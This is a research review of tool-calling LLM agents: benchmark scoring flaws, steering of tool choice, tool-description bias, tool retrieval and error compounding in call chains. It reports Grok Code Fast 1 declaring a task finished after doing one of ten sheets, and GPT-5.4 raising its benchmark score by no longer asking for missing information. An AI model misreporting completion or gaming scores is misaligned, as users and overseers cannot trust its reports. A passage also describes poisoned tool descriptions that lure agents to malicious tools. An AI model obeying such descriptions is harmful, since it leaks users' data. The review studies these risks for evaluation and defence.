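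Models do well on single-turn calls and much worse over several turns. CodingFleet lists a developer-reported score of 75.0% on the whole benchmark for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. On the multi-turn tasks alone, *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports 52.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 47.4% for V4 Flash. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, measured only 34.0% for GPT-5.4, lower than for an open model with 9 billion parameters, and investigated why.

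They found the problem in the tasks with missing information. Half of the multi-turn tasks remove a value from the user's message, or a function from the tool list, for one turn. The agent is supposed to ask for what is missing, but the scorer skips that turn, so asking or guessing makes no difference to the score there. The scripted user supplies the missing value or function on the next turn regardless of what the agent did. If the agent then asks again when the reference answer has a call, it fails the whole task.

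Each of these tasks has a matching version that includes the missing information, and Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to score how well agents decide whether to act. An agent should make the state-changing call when the information is present and hold back when it is missing. Decision accuracy is the average of the rates at which the agent does each correctly, so an agent that always acts or always holds back scores 50%.

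| Model | Official score on the tasks with missing information | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
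| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 ranked sixth of seven on the official score but first on decision accuracy. Its lead in decision accuracy is small enough that another sample of tasks might reverse it, but the official score clearly doesn't track the decision these tasks were built to test. Liu and Han then instructed GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions or refusing. Its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, while its decision accuracy barely changed. Tuning a model to this part of BFCL is therefore likely to produce an agent that asks fewer questions, even when it should ask.

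*Calibration is the Bottleneck* reached a similar conclusion by another method. In one category of tasks with missing information, DeepSeek V4 Pro took the intended kind of action in 26.0% of tasks but passed 45.5%.

Small differences between BFCL scores can also come from how the results are averaged. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recalculated results on 3,399 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-4.1-mini by 81.1% to 79.7% when every task counted equally, but lost by 76.9% to 77.6% when every category counted equally.

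### Reading the choice before the call

All of these scores are computed after the call, when a refund may already have gone out. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the choice of tool earlier, in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes from the prompt and updates layer by layer before it outputs a word.

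For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it and recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each prompt. The average of these is the tool vector:

vᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾

To predict the tool for a new request, they compared its hidden state with every tool vector and picked the one pointing in the most similar direction. To change the model's choice from tool a to tool b, they added part of the difference between the two vectors, without retraining the model:

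h ← h + α(v_b − vₐ)

With 15 invented tools and α = 0.7, this switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models. Random changes of the same size switched at most 3 of 210 pairs. The method was less reliable with names from real software. At the last layer, it affects only the first token of the tool's name, so it couldn't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`. In the middle layers, it worked better than raising the score of the target's name, which is evidence that part of the choice forms before the model starts to put the name into words.

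The prediction result is less impressive than the steering result, because a separate program that saw only the user's request identified the right tool about as well. The hidden state might therefore only reflect what the request is about. To test this, Wu and colleagues shuffled the tool list, which sometimes changes a model's choice while the request stays the same. In Gemma 3 4B, the hidden state predicted the new choice much more often than the old one. In Qwen 3 4B, it did no better than chance, and in Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was too small to pass the test they had set in advance.

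Tool vectors could help catch wrong calls so that they can be corrected, but the evidence for this is weak. A request almost equally close to two tool vectors is more likely to produce an error. On BFCL, ranking calls by this gap in closeness, smallest first, placed wrong calls above correct ones with a score of 0.74 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. But each model made only 10 to 19 errors, and most of the signal came from which tools happened to have example requests. Among the tool lists where nearly all the errors occurred, the score fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

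When Wu and colleagues tried automatic correction, replacing the most doubtful calls with the tool that the hidden state pointed to, accuracy on BFCL fell for every model, however many calls they replaced. A doubtful reading could at most be a reason to pause and ask the user, and nobody has yet tested whether that improves results. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which operators generally don't have when they use a hosted model. It doesn't yet help with argument errors, since attempts to steer the value of an input failed.

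## How descriptions and the number of tools affect the choice

A model chooses among tools mainly by reading their descriptions. When GPT-4.1 called the decoy unit converter, it may have done so because the description said "research-grade", but the decoy's name also differed from the working tool's. Researchers measure the effect of wording alone by giving a model several tools that do the same job and changing only the descriptions.

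### Identical tools, different descriptions

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave the model 258 requests from BFCL that each need one function, and for each one offered two copies of that function. The copies took the same inputs, and their names differed only in a final 1 or 2.

The order of the two copies mattered even when their descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and these figures overlap because a model can call both. It used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases, so it relied on the second copy alone in less than 1%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second copy correctly.

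When Faghih and colleagues tested changes to the description, they ran each request with the edited copy first and again with the original first, to cancel out the effect of order. Each cell below gives the edited copy's correct usage rate, then the original's.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the best tool, with a request for priority | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
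| A claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Google as the developer | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| A claim of 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| A usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |

Only the usage example gives the model information about how to call the tool, yet it had the smallest effect on GPT-4.1. The company name and the user count did not affect Qwen2.5-7B's choice, but it chose the copy described as the best much more often than the original. When several additions were combined, both models used the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original. GPT-4.1's overall rate of correct calls hardly changed because both copies worked equally well, so a benchmark that checks only whether the call was correct would miss the effect.

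Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, ran a similar test with services from a real marketplace. They formed 10 groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts or translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times with the list rotated, so that every service came first once. They measured bias as the distance from equal use:

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

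Here Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to service i. The result is the share of calls that would have to move to another service to make use equal. It is 0 if the model uses all five equally and 0.8 if it always picks the same one. Across seven models, the bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Bias towards positions in the list, calculated with the same formula, ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Position tended to matter most in groups where the model had no clear favourite. Most of the models favoured the same services.

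Changing the descriptions changed these preferences. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the description of the most popular service in each group with random text, about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted about 34% of choices. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects.

The two studies seem to conflict on boastful wording, which had little consistent effect on how often models used the marketplace services. But there were only 50 marketplace descriptions, and they differed in many ways at once, so a real effect could easily be hidden. Faghih and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which is better evidence that boastful wording makes models more likely to choose a tool when all else is equal.

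Some tool preferences come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service, and that service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Editing tool descriptions may not remove a preference learned this way.

If five services really are equivalent, the user loses nothing when the agent favours one of them, but the other providers lose business if they charge per call. The user is worse off if the favourite turns out to be slower, more expensive or less trustworthy than the others.

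### Incomplete documentation

Many real tool descriptions leave out something the model needs. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini et al., 2026) cites a study of 856 MCP tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) measured how missing documentation affects an agent. In one test, GPT-5 played chess by choosing one of three engines each turn to pick its move. The engines took the same inputs but had strength ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. With full descriptions, GPT-5 chose the strongest engine every time and played at a rating of 2341. Without them, it chose the strongest engine 24.9% of the time, less often than if it had picked at random, and its rating fell to 1572. The harm is somewhat smaller than that percentage suggests, because the middle engine is also good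 enough to beat a weak opponent.

In another test, Hallinan and colleagues described what each function did but not its parameters. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored zero because they kept calling functions with no inputs. A description can therefore be detailed enough for choosing a tool but not for using it.

Agents can repair some of these gaps by trial and error. In Hallinan and colleagues' method, the agent attempts some tasks, a second model reads the trajectories and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the cycle repeats. For the functions with missing parameters, this raised GPT-5's score from zero to 86%, compared with 95% when it had the original documentation. In the chess test, the share of best choices rose only from 24.9% to 29.1%.

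An older method, which tests each tool separately, left the strongest chess engine with a vague description. GPT-5 then always chose the second-strongest engine, whose description was more detailed. A developer who documents some tools well and others badly can unintentionally lead an agent to pass over the best one.

### Who controls the description

Since a few words in a description can multiply a tool's use, whoever writes the description has some control over what the agent does. With MCP, the server's developer usually writes it. A company could word its descriptions to take business from competitors. An attacker could word one to draw calls to a malicious tool, which would receive whatever data the agent put in the inputs.

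Blankenstein and colleagues cite several studies in which manipulated descriptions led models to choose malicious tools. One such attack targets systems that search a catalogue before showing the model a short list. It divides the tool's entry into two parts, one to get the tool onto the list and one to get the model to pick it. The attack often succeeded and got past the defences.

One defence is to shuffle the tool list for each request, which stops any tool from always benefiting from being first but doesn't remove the effect of the wording. Blankenstein and colleagues go further by taking the final choice away from the main model. A smaller model tries to pick out every suitable tool, and ordinary code chooses among its picks at random. In their tests, 99.6% of the smaller model's picks were suitable, and it found 88.6% of all the suitable tools. This method spread GPT-4.1 mini's calls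 much more evenly.

Choosing tools at random makes the choice fairer among honest providers. However, a malicious tool with a plausible description would still get its share of the calls, and the agent could no longer prefer a tool for good reasons such as price or reliability. An operator has more control if it decides which servers the agent can connect to and replaces their descriptions with its own neutral text. The operator would also need to review later changes, because a server can send a new description after the operator has approved the server.

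### Longer lists of tools

The choice also gets harder as the list grows. Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, started with BFCL requests and added unrelated functions until the list filled between about 8,000 and 120,000 tokens. The shortest lists had 49 tools on average and the longest had 741. They also moved the correct tool to different places in the list. These are the best and worst scores on the simplest requests, across all list lengths and positions:

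| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 94% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 9% |

Most of the decline came with the two longest lists, of about 417 and 741 tools. Common errors included badly formatted calls and calls to the wrong function. GPT-4o declined least, but Kate and colleagues saved money by testing it on fewer combinations of length and position, so it had fewer chances to do badly.

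In the longest lists, Llama 3.1 70B and ToolACE-8B tended to do better when the correct tool came late. This is compatible with the preference for the first of two identical copies, because either copy would work in that experiment, while here the model had to find the one correct tool among hundreds.

Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, argued that an agent should search a large tool catalogue first and read only the best matches. According to the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery, their method cut prompt tokens by more than half and raised tool-selection accuracy from 13.62% with the full catalogue to 43.13%, though the agent still chose wrongly more than half the time.

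Both studies came out in May 2025, and the models in the table are much older than today's best. Stronger models may handle long lists better. But Kate and colleagues added functions at random, while a real catalogue often has many similar tools, which makes the choice harder.

Long tool lists also use many tokens. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 per tool, before the agent had read the user's request. The harness sends the descriptions again at each step, so a task with 20 model calls would involve 1.1 million tokens of descriptions, although providers may charge less for repeated text.

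Other catalogues are more compact. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, counted about 65,000 tokens, or roughly 140 per function, for the 456 functions of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

Many server developers keep the tool list short by leaving out operations. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, but Mastouri and colleagues found that its MCP server offered 51 tools. Among the servers they could compare, the median exposed 19% of the available operations. An agent connected to ten such servers could still have hundreds of tools.

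### Searching for tools

Tool retrieval is the usual way to shorten the list. A simple version has these steps:

1. Before any request arrives, an embedding model turns each tool description into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. When the user writes, the same embedding model turns the request into a vector.
3. Software ranks the tools by how closely their vectors match the request's vector.
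4. The harness puts the descriptions of the top K tools into the model's context.
5. The model picks one of them and calls it.

*HumanMCP* (2026) tests this arrangement with 2,000 tools. The search returns ten candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses one without access to their search rankings.

Older search methods rank tools by the words they share with the request, so they fail when the two use different words. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about time dilation that needs a tool called `reflect_notes`. On the benchmark that includes this request, word matching ranked the correct tool first for 33% of requests, compared with about 60% for embeddings.

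Retrieval adds a factor to the product rule for tool calls. The agent can choose the right tool only if the search has found it:

P(right tool) = P(tool is in the list) × P(model picks it | it is in the list)

A longer list usually raises the first factor and lowers the second.

Searching only once, with the user's first message, can also miss tools the agent needs, because the message often states what the user wants without mentioning the steps to get there. The shopper's request to return a water bottle closely matches the description of the return tool, but has much less in common with `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which the agent needed first. Without a way to look up the customer or the order, the agent couldn't have processed the return. Other needs become clear only during the task, for example when an observation shows that the order hasn't been delivered and the agent has to cancel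 it instead.

An agent can deal with this by searching for tools again as it works. *ComplexMCP* (2026) compares giving the agent every tool, searching once at the start, and letting the agent call a search tool whenever it needs something new. *MCP-Zero* (2025) also has the agent request tools during the task. The agent can then base each search on what it has just learned, but it has to notice that it needs another tool.

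### Why one missing tool matters

When a task needs several tools, finding most of them is often no better than finding none. If a task needs four tools and each independently has an 80% chance of being in the list, all four will be there only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Zhang measured this directly. Completeness at K is the share of requests for which the top K tools include every tool the task needs. On ToolRet, a benchmark with 7,961 requests, Zhang compared five search methods that each returned ten tools:

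| Tools needed | Requests | Complete sets in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,402 | 58–67% |
| 2 | 1,937 | 26–53% |
| 3 | 1,089 | 9–23% |
| 4 or more | 533 | 8–17% |

More than half of the requests need only one tool, so an average over the whole benchmark hides how badly the methods do on the rest. An operator who relies on that average may also choose the wrong method, because the one that did best on single-tool requests fell behind others on requests that need several tools.

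Zhang then tested more methods on two harder sets of tasks, this time with up to 16 tools in the list. In the first set, AppWorld, the typical request needed six of 456 functions. The second set, MCP-Bench, has 257 tools from real MCP servers.

| Search method | Model calls per request | Complete on AppWorld | Complete on MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Embeddings (the better of two models) | 0 | 6.4% | 33.0% |
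| Split the request into parts, then search for each | 1 | 3.5% | 35.9% |
| AnyTool, in which agents browse the catalogue by category | 31–38 | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| COLT, a search model trained to find whole sets | 0 | 32.8% | 58.3% |

Of the two best methods, COLT needs training examples from the same catalogue, and Zhang used 75 to 90 of them. AnyTool needs no examples but took about five minutes per request. On AppWorld, COLT ranked 58% of the functions it missed between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would have recovered many of them. AnyTool usually found the function that the request described but stopped before finding the ones that supply its inputs, like an agent that finds the return tool but not the order lookup.

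To test how missing functions affect the outcome, Zhang gave a ReAct agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 the 16 functions that COLT had picked for each of 60 tasks. The agent succeeded in all 21 tasks for which the set included every function needed, and in 2 of the other 39. Some of those 39 tasks may have been harder, so Zhang ran them again with exactly the functions they needed, and the agent succeeded in 26. Missing functions therefore account for most of the failures. The agent couldn't search again in this test, so the gaps probably did more damage than they would to an agent that can.

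### When a high hit rate means little

Developers often judge a tool search by its hit rate, the share of requests for which the search returns at least one relevant tool. Repantis, Singh and colleagues point out that a search that returns a long list from a small catalogue can have a high hit rate by luck.

Take the catalogue of 58 tools and suppose that 4 are relevant to a task. If software picks 20 tools at random, 38 are left out. The chance that all four relevant tools are among those 38 is

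(38/58) × (37/57) × (36/56) × (35/55) ≈ 0.17

so the random list contains at least one relevant tool about 83% of the time. A search with a hit rate of 85% would be barely better than chance.

For a catalogue of N tools with R relevant ones, the general formula for a random list of K tools is

P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Repantis, Singh and colleagues compare the observed hit rate P_obs with this baseline in a measure they call Bits-over-Random:

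BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

A score of 0 means the search does no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles its performance relative to chance. The table shows the highest possible score for the 58-tool catalogue and the probability that a random list contains all four relevant tools.

| Tools in the list | At least one relevant tool by chance | All four by chance | Highest possible BoR |
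|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 0.001% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 1.1% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

The same correction can show that a high hit rate is well above chance. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 97.1% hit rate when selecting only 3 tools from a catalogue of 121. If one tool is relevant, three tools picked at random would include it about 2.5% of the time, so this search did about 39 times better than random selection, or 5.3 bits.

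Repantis, Singh and colleagues recommend shortening the list once the highest possible score gets close to zero. They also suggest that this loss of selectivity explains why agents with many tools choose badly. Their measure can't establish that, since showing all 58 tools scores zero because no search has taken place, yet the model can still read the descriptions and pick the right one. Their direct evidence that clutter reduces accuracy comes from a document classification test with no tools and only 50 queries in each condition. A model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when it received 100 documents instead of 10.

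The recommendation also depends on what counts as success. If a task needs all four tools, a random list of 20 would almost always fail, so a search that reliably finds all four in 20 is very good, even though its score for finding at least one can't exceed 0.28 bits. When an agent has to chain several calls, the measure needs a stricter rule, such as counting a search as successful only if it finds every required tool.

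### How many tools to show

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues used the chance-corrected measure to set the length of the list for each request. A small program goes through the ranked tools in order and decides after each one whether to stop. In training, it earns a reward if the list contains the correct tool. The reward is smaller for longer lists because they are more likely to contain the correct tool by chance. On 370 BFCL functions, the program's lists averaged about 7 tools and contained the correct one for 90.3% of requests, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50.

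They then tested whether shorter tool lists help the model choose, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 120 requests. The program in this test had different training settings and stopped sooner.

| List | Average length | Correct tool in list | Claude picks it when it is there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

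Claude chose more accurately from the shorter lists, but the fixed list of five still did slightly better overall because it included the correct tool more often. The overall difference of 1.6 points is about two requests, so it could easily be due to chance. The shorter lists may also have improved accuracy less than it appears, since they contained the correct tool mostly for easy requests.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues also report results for the 23 requests for which the search ranked the correct tool second to fifth. Claude picked the correct tool from fixed lists of five 60.9% of the time. When the adaptive lists included the correct tool, Claude picked it 76.8% of the time. But these lists included it for only 62.3% of the requests, so Claude was right about 48% of the time overall.

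The best number of tools to show also depends on how good the search is. When the same program used word matching on a benchmark where that works badly, it showed about 81 of the 100 candidate tools because it had no reliable sign of where to stop, whereas it showed about two with embeddings.

All of these requests needed exactly one tool. A list of two or three tools is too short for Zhang's AppWorld tasks, which typically need six functions. For a single lookup with a good tool search, the evidence supports listing only a handful of tools. For longer tasks, an operator has more reason to use a longer list, train the search to find complete sets, or let the agent search again. If the whole catalogue fits in the context, the operator can also skip the search and list every tool, which uses extra tokens at every step.

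How well repeated search works depends heavily on the model. Zhang cites GatewayBench, a benchmark for software that connects agents to many MCP servers. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered task success by 11.9 points on average when the agent saw every tool, and by 37.6 points when it had to find tools through layered search.

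## How errors spread along a chain of calls

Most tasks take several calls, and a wrong result from one call can end up in the inputs of the next. The simplest model of this extends the product rule from a single call to a whole chain. Suppose an agent gets each call right with probability a, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. The chance that all m calls are right is then

P(success) = aᵐ

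Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use this formula to argue that even very accurate models will fail at long tasks:

| Correct per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The water bottle return took four calls. An agent that gets 87.4% of its calls right, as in the earlier example, would get all four right only 58% of the time.

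The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose an agent still gets 99% of its calls right on average, but all of its errors fall in one task out of ten, where it gets only 90% right. It then completes about 90% of 100-call tasks, because nine in ten contain no errors. If the errors were spread evenly, it would complete 36.6%. An operator can't work out how often long tasks will succeed from the average rate per call alone.

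The assumption that agents never repair an error is also doubtful, since an agent that gets an error message can try something else. Some ways of scoring a chain can't detect repairs, which makes the assumption harder to test.

### Clean history and the agent's own history

To measure how much earlier mistakes hurt later calls, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, ran the same chains in two ways. In one, the harness gave the model a correct record of every earlier step, whatever the model had actually done (a clean history). In the other, the model continued from its own calls and their results. If pₜ is the share of correct calls with a clean history and gₜ is the share with the model's own history, the loss is

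Lₜ = 1 − gₜ/pₜ

Each tool in the test turned one whole number into another, using a formula the model couldn't see. The model had to pass on the latest number and choose the next tool according to whether that number was even or odd. A wrong choice produced a different number, which could change the right choice at the next step. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Calls in the chain | Correct with clean history | Correct with own history | Loss |
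|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

In chains of six calls, the model lost about 69% of the accuracy it had with a clean history. Its accuracy with a clean history also fell as the chains grew, so a longer context did some harm even without earlier mistakes. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a larger effect of context length in web agents, whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer interaction. Those agents mostly lost track of the goal and repeated themselves, even though the information they needed was still in the context.

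Llama 3.1 8B is a poor guide to stronger agents. The even-or-odd rule has two outcomes, so random guessing would score about 50%. Another small model, Allam 2 7B, often scored lower because it tended to apply the rule backwards. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 steps with its own history, so the test couldn't measure how it would behave after a mistake. An earlier version of the study's software would have failed to read 81% of Qwen's responses, which would have hidden the best result. In chains of four calls, six of Llama 3.3 70B's seven errors came on the last call and had no later call to affect, so its apparent immunity there rests on one error. In chains of six it lost 19%, although that figure is based on 12 tasks.

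### What a fixed answer path hides

The 69% loss also depends on the scoring. Noorain and colleagues compared each call with a single correct path, fixed in advance. Suppose that path runs through the number 902, but the model picks the wrong tool and gets 417. The reference answers for the later steps all follow from 902 and the hidden formulas, so the model can't work them out. Every later call counts as wrong, even if the model applies the rule correctly to 417.

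None of the 869 calls that followed an error counted as correct, and no model got back on the path in 580 chances. This is not evidence that models can't recover, because luck alone would have produced an expected 0.0058 returns, and a model that corrects a fifth of its mistakes would get the same score as one that never corrects any. With recovery ruled out, the results with the model's own history follow directly from multiplying the clean-history rates. The simple model does the same multiplication, so these results can't serve as evidence for it.

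The same problem could affect any benchmark that compares calls with a reference path the agent can't get back to. It is probably milder with ordinary tools, because an agent that has mixed up two item numbers can find the right one by looking up the order again. The models in this test could not recover the number 902.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the stored responses, counting a call as correct if it continued properly from the number the model had, even if that number was wrong. Scored this way, an earlier error lowered accuracy on later calls by 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for Allam 2 7B. The intervals are wide (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%), and copying a number from the previous turn is an easy test of handling inputs. But for these two models, most of the apparent damage came from continuing from a wrong number, and much less came from getting worse at the task.

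Scoring from the current state can pass calls that lead to the wrong outcome. If the shop's agent selects the desk lamp by mistake and then handles the lamp's return perfectly, every call after the mistake passes, but the shopper gets a refund for the wrong item. A benchmark that scores calls this way has to check the outcome separately.

### Chains of two to five calls

VAKRA, a benchmark by Naik and colleagues, scores an agent by rerunning its calls and checking whether the results contain all the required information, so an agent can depart from the expected path or correct a mistake and still pass. In the benchmark's multi-hop questions, the result of one call helps determine the next. These questions need about two calls on average, so the simple model predicts a success rate close to the square of the single-call rate.

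| Model | Single-call questions | Predicted for two calls | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 49.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 36.4% | 36.9% |
| Granite 4 Small | 50.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 22.6% | 32.7% |

Three of the models come close to the prediction, and the other two do much better than predicted. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions. When Naik and colleagues sorted the multi-hop questions by length, every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half of its accuracy as the chains grew from two calls to five. GPT-5.5 scored only 26.0% on another set that mixed tool calls with document searches, but some of those questions also had rules about which sources the agent could use, so chain length isn't the only cause of the low score.

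Much of the difficulty came from using results. On the single-call questions, GPT-5.5 chose the right tool 92.8% of the time, chose both the right tool and the right input values 81.8% of the time, and answered correctly from the result 70.4% of the time. In a chain, the agent also has to find a value in one response and carry it into the next call. GPT-5.5 did this correctly for 59.9% of 790 multi-hop questions, and Llama 3.3 70B for 7.7%. Llama averaged only 1.13 calls per multi-hop question, so it often made no second call.

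### Errors the agent can see

In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested much longer chains. Their benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks in 32 applications, such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. The agent software they started from ended the run when a call failed. They changed it to return the error to the model as an observation, so that the model could react and carry on.

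Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best among the models of the time, completing 38.6% of tasks in an average of 20.2 rounds of calls. If every round had to be right, that would mean a success rate of about 95.4% per round. But success didn't fall steadily as tasks got longer, though the formula predicts that it would. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by the average number of rounds they took. The longest group was about as hard as the middle one, and both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one.

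The agents could recover from some of their errors. Across models, Li and colleagues found no significant relation between how often tools returned errors and how often the model succeeded. They suggest that error messages may help a model learn how a tool works. Within most models, though, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. Both findings can be true because a model that explores more may cause more errors and also find more solutions. The comparison within a model may also exaggerate how much errors reduce success, because hard tasks produce more errors.

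A signalled failure is one that the tool's response reports, so the agent can react to it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the best of ten saved versions of a model and upload it with its documentation. Li and colleagues had planted mistakes in the test scripts, which produced error messages. The agent worked around these errors and found the right version, but it did not upload the images that the documentation used. This omission produced no error message, and the task failed.

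Some runs failed even though no call passed on a wrong result. Grok Code Fast 1 had to fill in one sheet for each year of the 1940s, but it declared the task finished after completing 1940, a failure that more accurate calls wouldn't have prevented.

### Faulty tools

An agent can also make a correct call and get a bad result. For *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke tools in 1,106 tasks. A tool might time out, lose an input before running, return a renamed field, wrap its answer in an unexpected format or contradict another tool. Every task could still be solved. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower with the faulty tools than with working ones.

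Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, the best of 12 models, succeeded 51.3% of the time across all the tasks, and GPT-5.4 succeeded 45.3%. The models did best with answers in an unexpected format, where they averaged 58%. They did worst, at 26%, when something between the agent and the tool changed or dropped the inputs. That fault can be hard to notice because the tool may return a normal result for inputs the agent never intended.

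Longer chains made faulty tools harder to handle, but less so than the simple formula predicts. The average success rate was 42% for tasks with up to three tools, 39% with four and 34% with five or more. Starting from 42% at three tools, the formula predicts no more than 24% for the longest group. This comparison is imperfect because tasks with more tools didn't necessarily contain more faults, and three-quarters of the tasks had exactly four tools. The models averaged 42.1% when the calls could run in parallel and 36.7% when each call needed the previous result, although GPT-4o and Kimi K2.6 did better on the dependent calls.

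After the first failed call, agents tried the same tool again 44% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. Models that retried more often were not clearly more successful. Tian and colleagues then let agents try again at the sampled tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds raised the models' scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points. A short hint about what was wrong with the tool raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the hint.

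Most of these agents could therefore have completed the task if they had known what the fault was. Nobody can supply such hints in ordinary use, because they would need to know in advance that the agent would fail and why. The closest practical equivalent is an error message that names the fault, so the tool's developer has some control over how well agents recover.

### Adding up errors or requiring none

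One theoretical result seems to contradict the simple model. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, conclude that errors grow only linearly with the number of calls, and that this rules out exponential failure. They give each response a distortion score Δₜ between 0 and 1, which combines missing or wrong facts with a measure of how far the response's meaning is from the reference. They then add up the scores for T calls:

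D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

No score exceeds 1, so the total can't grow faster than linearly. The mathematical work lies in showing how far a single run can stray from the expected total. Fan and colleagues assume that each response influences later ones less and less, by a factor β per step. They track the best forecast of the final total after t steps:

Zₜ = E[D(T) | everything up to step t]

New information can move this forecast up or down, but on average it leaves the forecast where it was. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Because influence fades, a single response in a simple chain can move the forecast by at most

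c = 1 + α/(1 − β)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a response can affect later ones. A standard theorem called Azuma's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − η,

D(T) − E[D(T)] < c √(2T ln(1/η))

The deviation in this bound grows with √T, more slowly than the total itself.

In experiments with three small models, distortion rose by about 0.5 per call in chains of up to 60 calls, which fits a straight line. But the guarantee is weak at these lengths. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and 95% confidence, it allows a ten-call total to exceed its expected value by about 34, though the total can't exceed 10. At 0.5 per call, the guarantee rules out no possible total until the chain reaches about 450 calls. Fan and colleagues tested a tighter limit fitted to their data, but for Qwen2 7B that limit was 9.15 out of a possible 10, so the model could hardly have exceeded it.

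Their finding that "semantic weighting" reduces distortion by 80% also calls for caution. The weighting makes the score depend less on matching facts and more on similarity of meaning, but it does not change the agent's answers.

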